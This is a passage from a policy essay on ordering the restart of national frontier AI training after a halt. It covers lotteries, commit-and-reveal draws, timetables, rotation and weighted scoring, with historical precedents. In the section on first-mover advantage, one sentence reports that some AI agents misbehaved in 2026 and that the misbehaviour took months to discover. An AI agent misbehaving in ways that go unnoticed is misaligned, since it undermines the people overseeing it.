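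They also have to fix the size of the cohorts. Suppose the draw sorts the states into m equal cohorts with an interval of T. The first cohort doesn't wait, the second waits T, and the last waits T(m − 1). Every state is equally likely to land in any cohort, so its expected wait is

T × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1)) ÷ m = T(m − 1) ÷ 2.

The longest wait is exactly twice that. With an interval of six months:

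| Eligible states | States per cohort | Cohorts (m) | Expected wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | none | none |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 24 | 2 | 12 | 33 months | 66 months |

Larger cohorts shorten the wait, but they give the inspectors more restarts to supervise at once.

A state will care about its rival's restart date as well as its own. Suppose a lottery sorts six states, including the United States and China, into three pairs that restart in turn. The two countries have a 20% chance of restarting together, and there is a 40% chance that China restarts first. In about 13% of draws, China would have a full year's head start, which is longer than the usual American lead. The United States has the same chances of restarting ahead of China.

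The parties could remove this risk by entering the United States and China in the lottery as a single pair. The pair, like each of the other four states, would still be equally likely to land in any of the three cohorts. The two countries might draw the last cohort, but neither would have to wait while the other trained.

The rules should also settle beforehand whether states may trade places after the draw. Free trading would undo much of what Stone values in a lottery, since money and pressure would again decide who trained first. A state with a good reason to give up its date, such as an unfinished data centre, could instead let the technical body choose a replacement from the next cohort by lot. A rival could still bribe a state to withdraw, but would have no guarantee of getting its place.

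### A draw that no state can rig

Governments that don't trust one another can use a commit-and-reveal draw, in which every state supplies part of the randomness. They are unlikely to trust a draw run on a machine that one of them built.

Six states can fall into three ordered pairs in 90 ways. The technical body publishes a numbered list of all 90 calendars, from 0 to 89, and the draw then goes as follows:

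1. Each state secretly picks a number from 0 to 89 at random.
2. It combines the number with its own name and a long string of random characters, and runs the result through a hash function, a standard calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse.
3. Each state publishes its hash. This is the commitment, because the state can no longer change its number without the hash failing to match.
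4. Once all six hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers and random strings, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
5. The technical body adds the six numbers, divides by 90 and takes the remainder. That is the number of the winning calendar.

If the states picked 41, 7, 88, 15, 60 and 33, the total would be 244. Dividing by 90 leaves a remainder of 64, so calendar 64 would apply.

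One honest state is enough to make the result random. The other five can conspire to fix the sum of their own numbers, but adding a secret random number to any fixed sum makes all 90 remainders equally likely. Without the random string, anyone could hash all 90 possible numbers and see which one matched. Including the state's name stops one state from copying another's commitment.

However, the last state to reveal its number can work out the result before anyone else and, if it dislikes the calendar, force a new draw by refusing to reveal. The agreement could penalize refusal with a place in the last cohort. To stop a state from refusing for an ally's sake, the parties could split each number into coded pieces and distribute the pieces among themselves, so that a majority of them could recover the number without its owner.

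The American draft lottery of 1969 is a good reason to use a more careful procedure than drawing slips of paper from a bowl. On 26 November 1969 President Nixon ordered a random draw to decide which young men the military would call up first, and officials held it five days later. *The 1969 Draft Lottery Didn’t Solve Nixon’s Problems* (The Saturday Evening Post, 2019) describes how they put each date of the year into a plastic capsule, mixed the capsules in a shoebox, poured them into a jar and drew them one at a time. The first date drawn was 14 September, so men born on that day were first in line.

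In the 1969 US draft lottery, men born late in the year tended to get lower numbers, which meant an earlier call-up. The University of Notre Dame gives a correlation of −0.226 between birthday and draft number. A fair draw would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 50,000 attempts. The organisers had loaded the capsules month by month and not mixed them well, and according to an account published by Occidental College, the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top. Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, warned that it is not easy to achieve randomness by mixing capsules in a bowl. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, showed that many different statistical tests detect the failure.

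This could happen without anyone cheating. Statisticians could prove that something had gone wrong because the draw had put 366 dates in order. A single draw of six states would give far too little data to reveal the same fault. If the state that came last disputed the result, neither it nor the others could show whether the draw had been fair unless everyone could check the method.

### Chance and safety

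Even a perfect draw may seem a poor way to decide something that affects everyone's safety. Suppose a serious accident is likely to happen at a rate of a per year in one state after it restarts and at a higher rate, b, in another. If the safer state goes first, the risk during the interval T is about aT. If the parties toss a coin, the average risk is (a + b)T ÷ 2. Chance therefore adds about

(b − a)T ÷ 2.

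If two states have serious-accident rates of 1% and 10% a year and one resumes training six months before the other, choosing the first by coin toss adds an average of 2.25 percentage points to the risk of a serious accident, compared with letting the safer state go first. That is a large added risk to accept just to avoid an argument about the order.

Supporters of a lottery can reply that only states that already meet a safety standard should enter it. Stone mentions a similar proposal from the psychologist Barry Schwartz, that universities admit a tenth of their students at random from applicants above a baseline. If the standard excluded every state with a rate above 2%, a coin toss between two qualifying states could add at most half a percentage point.

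No one can measure such rates precisely from a few years' record, so a technical body that tried to rank two qualifying states by risk might often rank them in the wrong order. This supports using a lottery, because drawing lots reduces safety very little when the evidence doesn't show which state is riskier. If the evidence does show this, ignoring it would be reckless, and the qualifying standard should be strict enough to exclude the riskier state.

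The reply is weaker for the first training run that goes beyond the level reached when the halt began. That run could bring dangers that no standard had anticipated, and a small difference in skill between two qualifying teams might matter more than in any later run. The parties could choose the state for that run on merit and draw lots for the other places, or give the first cohort a very low ceiling.

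A lottery also gives states no reason to exceed the standard, because a state that barely meets it has the same chance of going early as the most careful one. Giving states extra tickets for stronger oversight would restore some of that incentive, if the parties could agree on how to score oversight.

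## Ordering by negotiated timetable or rotation

Even with a fair lottery, governments must sign an agreement before they know their places in the order. Many would rather negotiate the dates and see them in writing before they sign. They could agree on a timetable, in which each state restarts once, on a fixed date, and then continues training, or on a rotation, in which states take turns and each must stop again when its turn ends.

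With three states and six-month intervals, the difference looks like this:

| Half-year | Who trains under a timetable | Who trains under a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A, B and C | C |
| 4 | A, B and C | A |

C waits a year either way, but under the timetable it doesn't have to wait again. Under the rotation, inspectors never have more than one state to watch, but every state is idle two-thirds of the time, and every six months a government has to shut down a training programme that is running well.

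A timetable appeals mainly because nobody has to measure anything to know that a date has arrived. But the date arrives whether or not the state is ready, and everyone knows it in advance. Finke notes that an agreement with a known end might have to limit preparations as well as training, which would make it harder to enforce. In a staggered restart, each state would have its own date to prepare for. The fastest plan he cites for a gigawatt data centre takes twelve months, so a state with a three-year wait could easily have one ready to switch on when its date arrives.

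### The battleship timetable of 1922

The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited capital ships (battleships and other very large warships). In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy build none for ten years. New Zealand's delegate explained in a report, now in the National Library of New Zealand, that the negotiators found this too simple and replaced it with a schedule of fixed dates when each power could build.

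The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set a permanent ceiling on each power's total tonnage. Its replacement tables gave the years in which each power could begin building new ships. The British edition, in the treaty archive of Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), also lists the number of modern ships in each fleet, meaning those later than the Battle of Jutland in 1916.

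| Power | Ceiling (tons) | Ratio | Modern ships, including those it could finish or start at once | Further new ships from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 3 | 1931 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 | 3 | 1931 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 2 | 1931 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 0 | 1927 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 0 | 1927 |

The differences in the last column are mostly due to those in the fourth. The three strongest powers already had modern battleships, and two of them had arranged to get more. Britain could start two new ones immediately, and the United States could finish two that were under construction. France and Italy had no modern battleships, and their old ships would have been older still by 1931. Engvig writes in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that France won its early tonnage so that it could modernise an ageing fleet.

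In general, a power could lay down a new ship 17 years after the old one was completed and replace the old one after 20. France and Italy got exceptions to both this rule and the ten-year stop. Under the French table, reproduced by the online archive ibiblio, France would lay down 35,000 tons in 1927 and again in 1929. When it finished the first of these ships in 1930, it would scrap the battleships *Jean Bart* and *Courbet*, then 17 years old. Italy could also lay down ships in 1927 and 1929.

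The early dates were also part of a bargain, because Hughes needed France's consent. France had asked for ten new ships totaling 300,000 tons or more. Hughes's letter to the French prime minister, Aristide Briand, appears in the Morning Oregonian's *Notes by Which Mr. Hughes Brought France Back in Line Are Published* (1921). In it, Hughes calculated that if France cut its fleet in the same proportion as the United States, it would keep only 102,000 tons of capital ships. He offered 175,000 and added that without a treaty, Britain and the United States would soon each have more than six times France's tonnage. Briand accepted the figure for capital ships but refused any matching cut in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines.

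France therefore agreed to a permanent ceiling one-third the size of Britain's. In return it got more tonnage than its existing fleet justified, a four-year head start over the others, and freedom to build smaller ships. It still resented the ratio, and when it ratified the treaty in 1923, its representative declared that the tonnage figures did not reflect the importance of each power's maritime interests.

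The leaders gave up very little by making this concession. By the end of 1930 France could have laid down 70,000 tons of new ships, about 13% of the British or American ceiling, and it would have had to scrap old ships as it finished the new ones. Leaders can easily give an early place to a state that cannot use it to overtake anyone. In an AI timetable, the United States and China might similarly let a weaker state restart years before them, provided its ceiling stayed below the level of their existing models.

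### What became of the dates

France didn't lay down a battleship in 1927 or 1929. Engvig blames a shortage of money and slow dockyards, and adds that the government gave expensive battleships a low priority because it preferred cruisers and submarines. In February 1930, The Spectator (1930) reported that France had stated in a memorandum that it had used none of its 70,000 tons, but would now have to use some or all of it because of "a new type of battleship". Germany, which the treaty did not cover, had designed a small, heavily armed ship that could outgun any cruiser.

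That spring, the five powers met in London and changed the timetable. They gave up their right to lay down replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, according to the text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* on NavWeaps. Britain had earlier proposed something similar, extending the accepted life of a battleship from 20 years to 26, according to a document published by the U.S. State Department. France and Italy could still build the ships they had been entitled to start in 1927 and 1929, and under another clause, a power that delayed replacing a ship kept its right to do so.

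The United States, Britain and Japan had waited nine years for the date when they could resume building battleships, and as it approached they agreed to wait six more. The extension ended on 31 December 1936, the day the Washington treaty lapsed. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so.

France finally laid down the *Dunkerque* in December 1932 and a sister ship, the *Strasbourg*, two years later. At 26,500 tons each, the ships were within France's rights and modest by the standards of the day, but Engvig says they spurred Italy and Germany to lay down fast battleships of their own. According to Marriner, in *The Chargé in France (Marriner) to the Secretary of State*, the French navy minister told an American diplomat in mid-1934 that Italy had authorised 35,000-ton battleships and that France saw no need for any, but France was planning one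 of that size less than a year later.

A British member of parliament asked whether France would break the treaties by laying down another 35,000 tons. It had already laid down 53,000, so the total would reach 88,000, well past its early allowance of 70,000. The First Lord of the Admiralty replied that France had signed the London treaty but never ratified it, and that the Washington treaty let it lay down 175,000 tons altogether, so he saw nothing to protest about (Hansard, 1935). Time's *Naval Conference* reported that by early 1936 Italy was building two 35,000-ton ships and France was planning two more.

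The early places would probably have done less harm if France and Italy had used them on time. Two French ships begun in 1927 and 1929 would have replaced worn-out ones in a quiet decade, but the same tonnage, begun after 1932, helped to start a building race. An AI timetable could avoid this by cancelling any place that a state leaves unused for a year, but that would push states to train before they were ready. It would be safer to let a state keep its place and require it to give several months' notice and pass a new inspection if it starts late.

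Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it was ending the treaty, two days before the deadline. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Saito objected to the ratio system. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, US Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied that every nation wanted equal security, but he denied that peace could rest on equal armaments, since nations had different defensive needs.

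Japan had the same starting date as Britain and the United States, but its ceiling was 60% of theirs for as long as the treaty lasted. Japan's note contains nothing about who could build in which year. A state may accept a later date more easily than a permanently lower limit. If the negotiators of a restart have limited goodwill, they should probably use it to agree that all the ceilings will eventually be equal.

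Finke regards the Washington treaty as a relative success, and for its first decade that seems right. The three largest navies stopped laying down battleships, apart from two British ones. But much of the competition moved elsewhere. Engvig describes all five navies turning to cruisers of just under 10,000 tons, the largest size that escaped the limits on capital ships. States waiting to resume frontier training could likewise compete in other ways, such as building data centres, collecting data and improving algorithms, each of which would speed up their eventual restart.

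### How the EU passes round its presidency

The best-known example of a working rotation is the presidency of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states meet to pass laws. Each state in turn chairs most of the Council's meetings for six months. With 27 members, a full round takes thirteen and a half years, so the Council publishes the order long in advance. The present list runs to the end of 2030. The deadline for deciding what comes next is 31 December 2029, according to a summary of a press release by the Council of the European Union (2016).

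The list has had to change at short notice. Britain was due to take over in July 2017, but it voted to leave the EU in June 2016 and gave up its turn on 20 July. According to VRT NWS's *Estonia, not Belgium, taking over EU presidency from Britain*, Belgium had offered to fill the gap, which would have left the other states' dates unchanged. The alternative was for Estonia, next in line, to start six months early and for the states behind it to move up too.

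The governments could not agree on Belgium, according to The Baltic Times' *It's final*, so they moved everyone to an earlier date. Estonia had less than a year to prepare and would not have chosen the change, though its prime minister said that the presidency was "not something with which to play hot potato". A diplomat told Rappler that Austria had reservations because its new dates fell in an election period, and that it might swap with Romania. The table that the Council of the European Union adopted on 26 July puts Austria in the second half of 2018, directly before Romania, so Austria seems to have accepted the new dates. Croatia, which had not been on the old list, got the last slot, the first half of 2020, which the move had left empty.

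The whole revision took six days. An AI agreement could copy some of it, such as publishing the order years ahead, setting a deadline for extending it, and adding newcomers at the end. Moving every later state up when one gives up its restart date would be a worse idea, because each would begin six months before its inspectors had planned to be there. Leaving the date empty would be safer, and a state that badly wanted it could ask for it.

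Governments could settle the order so quickly because little was at stake. A presidency brings some prestige and influence over the agenda, but it lasts only six months, and governments that have to wait for it do not fall permanently behind.

### When a state will wait its turn

Frontier training is worth much more than a chairmanship, so a state with a late place in the order will be tempted to restart early. A simple calculation gives the point at which it would rather wait.

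Let b be what restarting now is worth to the state, and suppose its date is T periods away. Let d, the discount factor, be the share of that value which survives each period of delay. Restarting on the proper date is then worth d^T × b today. If the state also receives compensation worth s for waiting, waiting is worth

s + d^T × b.

If it breaks rank and restarts now, it gets b and suffers a penalty, p. That is worth b − p. The state waits when

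s + d^T × b ≥ b − p,

which rearranges to

s + p ≥ (1 − d^T) × b.

The right-hand side is the cost of waiting, and compensation and the penalty together have to cover it.

Suppose restarting now is worth $100 billion to state C, C's restart date is a year away, and each half-year of delay cuts that value by a tenth. Then d is 0.9 and T is 2, so restarting on time is worth 0.9² × 100 = $81 billion and the wait costs C $19 billion. If C restarts early, it faces sanctions that would cost it $20 billion, but it thinks there is a 40% chance that the others would catch it and impose them, so the expected penalty is $8 billion. C will wait if the other parties offer it at least the remaining $11 billion.

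The answer depends heavily on d:

| Wait | Cost if d = 0.9 | Compensation needed | Cost if d = 0.7 | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $10bn | $2bn | $30bn | $22bn |
| One year | $19bn | $11bn | $51bn | $43bn |
| Two years | $34bn | $26bn | $76bn | $68bn |
| Five years | $65bn | $57bn | $97bn | $89bn |

A state may have a low d because it doubts that its date will ever come, as well as because it is impatient. Suppose that in each half-year C loses 5% of the value through delay alone and sees a 5% chance that the others will change the agreement and cancel its turn. Then d is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.9. If C puts that chance at 25%, d falls to about 0.7 and the compensation for a one-year wait rises from $11 billion to about $43 billion. Distrust would be the largest cost of a long timetable. States that remember 1930, when the leading naval powers postponed a date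 by six years just before it arrived, will want their own dates to be hard to change without their consent.

The penalty is also less dependable than it looks, because much of it would be lost reputation. Finke thinks reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and it is uncertain whether they will. He mentions other proposals to let the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that they can stop a violator's chips. That would raise p greatly, but no such system exists on the scale a halt would need.

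A withdrawal clause can also undercut the penalty. Finke recommends four months' notice, so C could withdraw and restart after four months. In the example, that would be worth about $93 billion, compared with $81 billion for waiting the full year. Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances, and would omit the clause if no state outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. A long timetable needs one of those restrictions, or no state will accept a wait longer than the notice period.

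### Paying for a later place

Compensation works only if the state loses it by restarting early, so the timing of the payment matters as much as the amount. If the others give C its $11 billion on the first day, C keeps the money whatever it does next. It then compares $92 billion for restarting early with $81 billion for waiting, and restarts early.

The parties could therefore pay C in arrears, and about $6.5 billion at the end of each half-year would be enough to keep it waiting from the start. The bargain gets better for C halfway through, because it is then only six months from both restarting and receiving another payment. C would have to trust the others to pay, so before the first state restarts, they could put the full sum in an account that the technical body controls.

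States with early places have the best reason to contribute. If A values restarting as highly as C does, A saves $19 billion by not having C's place, so it could pay C's $11 billion and still be $8 billion better off. When the order exists for everyone's safety, for instance because inspectors can handle only a few restarts at a time, it also seems fair for all parties to share the cost.

Compensation can take forms other than money. France accepted extra tonnage and the freedom to build submarines. A state waiting to resume training could receive chips for running existing models, a seat on the executive council, or a ceiling that rises faster once it resumes. The faster-rising ceiling looks especially useful because it addresses the fear of staying behind, but it also carries the most risk, since the state with the least recent experience would be scaling up fastest.

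Some states will not agree to go later for any payment. If C is a great power and A is its rival, the $100 billion stands for something closer to national survival, and C may think that A's head start would destroy most of it. No sum that A would pay could then compensate C. This is another argument for giving the United States and China the same date and using compensation for the states behind them.

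### Would turns suit AI?

Frontier training is poorly suited to rotation, which works for jobs that each holder can finish and hand over. The first problem is the length of a turn.

At the rate used earlier for H100 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days. A state with 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days and could complete six such runs in a six-month turn, while a state with 10,000 chips would need over nine months for one. Engineers can save a half-trained model and resume training in the state's next turn, but in a rotation of six states they would wait two and a half years, by which time the design would be obsolete. Letting a state finish any run it had begun would help, but turns would then overlap and inspectors would have to watch several states at once.

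The results of a turn also last after the turn ends. Suppose A and B both start with models that score 150 on Epoch AI's capability index, and each gains 7 points in a six-month turn, the recent pace of progress.

| After | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A's first turn | 157 | 150 |
| B's first turn | 157 | 157 |
| A's second turn | 164 | 157 |
| B's second turn | 164 | 164 |

If A and B alternate turns and A goes first, A is always ahead or level, even though both states get the same number of turns. They could correct this by reversing the order each round, so that the turns run A, B, B, A. B would then lead after the third turn, and each state would have been ahead once. But B would have to trust A to stop after its first turn and not train again for a full year, while B trained twice.

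Even the corrected version assumes that a turn is worth 7 points to everyone. If A can use its better model to speed up its research while it waits, its next turn will be worth more than B's, and the lead could grow. Leaks could shrink the lead, because B can make its own turn more productive by studying A's published results, training on the outputs of A's model, or stealing the model. B then loses less by waiting, and A has a reason to keep everything secret.

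Rotation also multiplies the cost of waiting. With six states and six-month intervals, each state waits only once under a timetable, for two and a half intervals on average, but under a rotation it waits five intervals every time its turn ends. If d is 0.9 and each turn is worth $100 billion, that wait costs $41 billion, so after the same $8 billion penalty every state would need to be paid about $33 billion in every round. These payments would have to total nearly $200 billion every three years, and the parties would mostly be paying one another.

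A timetable is therefore much better than rotation for national training programmes. Rotation might work for a single shared training centre, where states took turns choosing the experiments and every state kept the results.

### Narrowing the first mover's advantage

A timetable still lets whoever starts first build a lead, and the parties have several ways to limit it.

The simplest option is to keep the intervals short. At the recent pace, a six-month head start is worth 7 points and a three-month one half that. In the earlier example, a three-month wait would cost C about $5 billion, which is less than the expected penalty, so C would wait without compensation. But shorter intervals also give everyone less time to learn from the first restart. OpenAI took up to three months to discover some of its agents' misbehaviour in 2026, so with three-month intervals a second group of states could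 restart before anyone knew what had gone wrong in the first. Six months looks more sensible for the first interval, and later ones could be shorter.

Sharing results could mean almost anything, but at a minimum the first states to restart could report their runs in advance. The Washington treaty offers a model, because it required each power to tell the others promptly when it authorised a new battleship, when it laid the ship down, how large the ship would be and when it was finished. A battleship took about three years to build, so rivals had time to respond. A training run may take a month, so a report on the day it starts would give them much less time.

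The parties could go further and require the first states to share what they learn about safety, such as how a model misbehaved in tests and which safeguards failed. This would benefit everyone, not only the waiting states, because later developers could avoid repeating a dangerous mistake. Sharing safety findings would do little to close a gap in capability, however. Sharing training methods would close it faster, but could spread techniques that the halt was meant to contain.

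Giving the waiting states access to the first mover's models addresses their losses more directly. If hospitals, companies and laboratories in C can use A's new model on the same day and at the same price as those in A, then C's economy loses little by waiting and b is smaller. This would satisfy a state that wants frontier AI mainly for growth, but not one that worries about A's army. It would also leave C dependent on a service that A could switch off.

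The agreement could reduce that dependence by requiring A to stop training if it cut off C's access. C could also run a copy of the model in its own data centres, but A would then have to worry about theft. Negotiators would also have to decide whether C may train on the model's outputs. A would want to forbid this, but allowing it up to C's current ceiling seems a reasonable compromise, since C could improve its models while it waited and stay within a limit it had already accepted.

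## Combining several criteria into one order

Governments that bargain over restart dates already combine several criteria, because each privately weighs its rivals' strength, size and openness before deciding what to accept. They could instead agree on a public rule for weighing the criteria. They might rank states by a weighted points total, rank them on one criterion and use a second only to break ties, or set a minimum standard and order the states that meet it by lottery or timetable.

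The three methods can give very different orders. Suppose the technical body has scored five invented states out of 100 on each criterion. These are not the states A to F from earlier examples.

| State | Verification | Safety | Capability | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40 | 100 | 25 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 90 | 95 |
| C | 90 | 80 | 50 | 5 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 20 | 100 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 30 | 1 |

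A has the best models and the worst safety record. C is the easiest to check and has the best safety record, but it has a small population. Here a high capability score counts in a state's favour, which means the parties have chosen to let leading states go first.

### Adding up weighted points

In a points system, the parties give each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A state's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion. For example, the parties could weight verification, safety and capability equally, or they could give 0.5 to verification, 0.3 to safety and 0.2 to population.

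| State | Equal weights | Total | Place | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (70 + 40 + 100) ÷ 3 | 70.0 | 2 | 35 + 12 + 5 | 52.0 | 5 |
| B | (50 + 60 + 90) ÷ 3 | 66.7 | 3 | 25 + 18 + 19 | 62.0 | 3 |
| C | (90 + 80 + 50) ÷ 3 | 73.3 | 1 | 45 + 24 + 1 | 70.0 | 2 |
| D | (60 + 70 + 20) ÷ 3 | 50.0 | 5 | 30 + 21 + 20 | 71.0 | 1 |
| E | (80 + 50 + 30) ÷ 3 | 53.3 | 4 | 40 + 15 + 0.2 | 55.2 | 4 |

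D goes from last to first and A from second to last, although nothing about either state has changed.

The weights determine how much of one criterion can make up for a lack of another. If verification has a weight of 0.5 and population a weight of 0.2, a state can make up for 10 missing points of verification with 25 extra points of population. Anyone who proposes these weights has to defend that trade, which seems hard because a larger population does not make a hidden data centre easier to detect.

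The order depends as much on the scales as on the weights, so an agreement that fixed the weights but left the scales for later would settle very little. D's population score is 20 times C's because the scores rise in proportion to population. If each tenfold rise in population added 50 points instead, C would score 35 and A would score 70, while D would stay at 100. With the same weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the order would then become C, D, B, A, E. With equal weights, reversing the capability scale so that trailing states score highest would change the order to C, D, E, B, A.

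### What each state would demand

If the five governments knew these scores, they would have no reason to discuss weights in the abstract.

| State | What it would ask for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A | More weight on capability, less on safety | It is first on capability and last on safety |
| B | Capability and population, and no minimum for verification | It is second on both, and last on verification |
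| C | Verification and safety, and no lottery | It is first on both |
| D | Population, and no minimum above 60 for verification | It is first on population and last on capability |
| E | A lottery, or failing that, verification alone | C beats it on every criterion |

A would overtake C if the parties raised the weight on capability only slightly, from a third to just over three-eighths, and split the rest equally between verification and safety. B could accept a wide range of weights, because with only capability and population in the formula it comes first whenever capability has between about 7% and 87% of the weight. E can't come first under any weights, since C has a higher score in every column. E would therefore argue on principle against using points.

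B also comes third and E fourth under both formulas in the table. If they cared only about their own places, they could support whichever side offered them more, perhaps in money or access to models.

Under the second formula, moving 0.01 of the weight from population to verification is enough to put C in first place instead of D. With weights of 0.51, 0.3 and 0.19, C scores 70.85 and D scores 70.6. Negotiators would spend weeks on that 0.01, and their argument would be about whether C or D should go first.

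There is a case for fixing weights and scales before anyone knows the scores, but this can work only in part, because everyone already knows the populations and the public can test most models' capabilities. Verification and safety scores, however, will change during the halt, so states that fix those weights when they sign can't be sure whom they will favour, and each has time to improve its scores. A formula that relies mainly on verification and safety is therefore easier to agree on early than one that relies on population or capability.

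### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the parties would rank states by one criterion, such as verification, and use another, such as safety, only to break ties. Words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with the second letter mattering only when the first is the same.

Ranking the states by verification score gives the order C, E, A, D, B. No two states tie, so safety doesn't affect the order. A restarts before D because it scores 10 points better on verification, even though its safety record is 30 points worse. Precise scores rarely tie, so a second criterion that only breaks ties rarely affects the order.

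The parties could create ties by grouping the verification scores into bands. With bands of 20 points, C and E fall in the top band (80 to 100), A and D in the next (60 to 79), and B below them. Safety then decides the order within each band, which gives C, E, D, A, B. But a one-point difference at the edge of a band can change the order. If E scored 79 on verification instead of 80, it would join A and D in the second band and fall behind D, which has a better safety record.

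Strict priority suits broad categories with many members. Before the United States entered the Second World War, the US Army planned to discharge soldiers this way, according to Time's *Lift for Morale*. Soldiers whose dependants were suffering hardship would leave first, then men over 28, and then everyone else, including married men, once they had served a year. The Army could expect many men in each group, but with five states and precise scores, almost every group would have only one member.

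Ranking the criteria, unlike using points, prevents a state from making up for weak verification with a large population. It also leaves the parties less to negotiate, since they can rank four criteria in only 24 ways.

### A threshold, then a lottery or timetable

The third method treats some criteria as requirements. If the parties set a verification threshold of 60, B is excluded until it improves. A, C, D and E qualify, and they could either negotiate dates or draw lots, which would give each a 25% chance of going first.

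B comes third under both points formulas because its models and population make up for its being the hardest state to check. A verification threshold prevents this. It also addresses a weakness in adding points, which assumes that each criterion matters by the same amount whatever the other scores are. But outsiders' ability to check a state matters more when the state is very capable, and no sum of separate points reflects this.

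The threshold also gives B a much stronger reason to admit inspectors. Suppose B admits enough of them to raise its verification score from 50 to 60. With the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 weights, its total rises from 62 to 67 and it is still third, but with the threshold it is allowed to train.

However, states will also fight over where to set the threshold. D qualifies with exactly 60, so a threshold of 61 would exclude it. If the parties added a minimum safety score of 50, A would fail and only C, D and E could restart, so the two states with the best models would both have to wait. Leading states are the hardest to keep in a halt, so an agreement that did this would probably lose them, and all the parties would know that when they set the threshold.

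The parties could make that less likely by pairing the threshold with provisional dates. B might have a restart date from the beginning and lose it only if its verification score was still below 60 when the date arrived. B would then know what it had to do and by when, and the others could help it reach the threshold. A lottery could assign the dates just as well, as long as states still had to pass the threshold to use them.

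### How the US Army sent soldiers home in 1945

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the US Army used points to order a far larger queue than this one. It had to decide which of several million soldiers would go home, which would occupy Germany and which would go on to fight Japan. After the First World War it had sent whole divisions home together, but this would have been unfair in 1945 because many older divisions were full of replacements who had only just arrived.

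The Army therefore scored each soldier separately. The National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered* lists the values:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Each month in the Army | 1 |
| Each month overseas | 1 more |
| Each campaign | 5 |
| Each medal for merit or valour | 5 |
| Each Purple Heart (for a wound in action) | 5 |
| Each dependent child, up to three | 12 |

A soldier needed 85 points for discharge. Someone with 30 months in the Army, 18 of them overseas, three campaigns and one Purple Heart had 30 + 18 + 15 + 5 = 68. Each child added 12 points, as much as six months overseas, because a month overseas also counted as a month in the Army. One child brought him to 80, which was not enough, and a second brought him to 92.

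*The American Soldier* (Stouffer, Suchman and colleagues, 1949) describes how the idea came from the Army's own social scientists. They surveyed representative samples of soldiers around the world about who should leave first, although the Secretary of War had banned opinion polls in the Army as recently as May 1941. The soldiers put length of service, overseas duty, combat and parenthood ahead of criteria such as age, marriage and skills that industry needed. The final values matched the wishes of the largest possible number of soldiers closely, though not exactly, and President Roosevelt defended the plan by saying that the soldiers had chosen the order themselves.

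Yank (1944), the Army's magazine, explained that the Army would first grade each soldier on how essential he was to the rest of the war, and then discharge "the surplus nonessential men with the most points". A newspaper report, *Army Lists Plans For Discharges*, warned that even a man with enough points would stay if he was needed for the war against Japan. A similar system would work for states, which would first have to meet a threshold for verification and safety and would then be ordered by points.

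In *Equity*, the economist Peyton Young suggests why such a mixture can seem fair. He finds that no major theory of justice explains how societies settle these questions in practice, and argues that equity is a balance of need, desert and social utility that follows no single formula. The Army's rules cover need by counting children, desert by counting service and combat, and social utility by keeping essential men. If Young is right, nobody can work out the correct weights for a restart from first principles, and the parties will have to find out what people accept.

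Asking soldiers how to award points worked for the Army partly because there were so many of them. A father who favoured points for children was one of thousands of respondents, so his answer had almost no effect on his own place. If only five states were asked, each could change the result and would answer to improve its own place in the order.

The museum describes complaints from soldiers who lost out. Childless veterans resented new arrivals with children, and combat troops resented clerks who earned the same monthly points overseas. Members of the Women's Army Corps had little chance of earning combat awards, and the Army set their minimum at 44 points instead of 85, according to La Crosse Public Library. A restart formula would need a similar adjustment for a state that had no chance to build a safety record because it had never had a frontier developer.

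Stouffer and colleagues report that soldiers' response to the Army's points system was remarkably favourable overall, except among the minorities who felt it put them at the greatest disadvantage. Their own office had proposed the policy, which is a reason for some caution. But they also found that most men still approved of the points even after many had become angry at how slowly the Army was releasing people. The points set the order of discharge but not its speed, and thousands of soldiers protested in London, Paris, Germany and the Philippines in the winter of 1945, when the war was over and they were still in uniform. A restart agreement should set how fast the queue will move as well as its order, because a state that accepts fourth place may no longer accept it if the queue stops.

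### Published scores and no favours

Before the points system, commanders chose which men went home under a rotation scheme, often without explaining why. The War Department's *What the Soldier Thinks* (1944) quotes a soldier who believed his commanding officer had sent home the men he had trouble with and kept the good workers. In one far northern area, only a third of the men thought rotation had worked fairly. In another survey, soldiers who said their officers didn't keep them informed were two and a half times as likely to think their work wasn't worthwhile as those who said they were told all they needed to know. Unhappy soldiers may also be quicker to blame their officers, so the lack of information may not explain the whole difference.

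Publishing every party's scores, with the reasons for them, would let each state check that the technical body had added correctly and see which improvement would gain it the most points. The scores give away much less than the evidence behind them, some of which would have to stay confidential because smugglers could exploit a weakness in a state's monitoring if they knew where it was.

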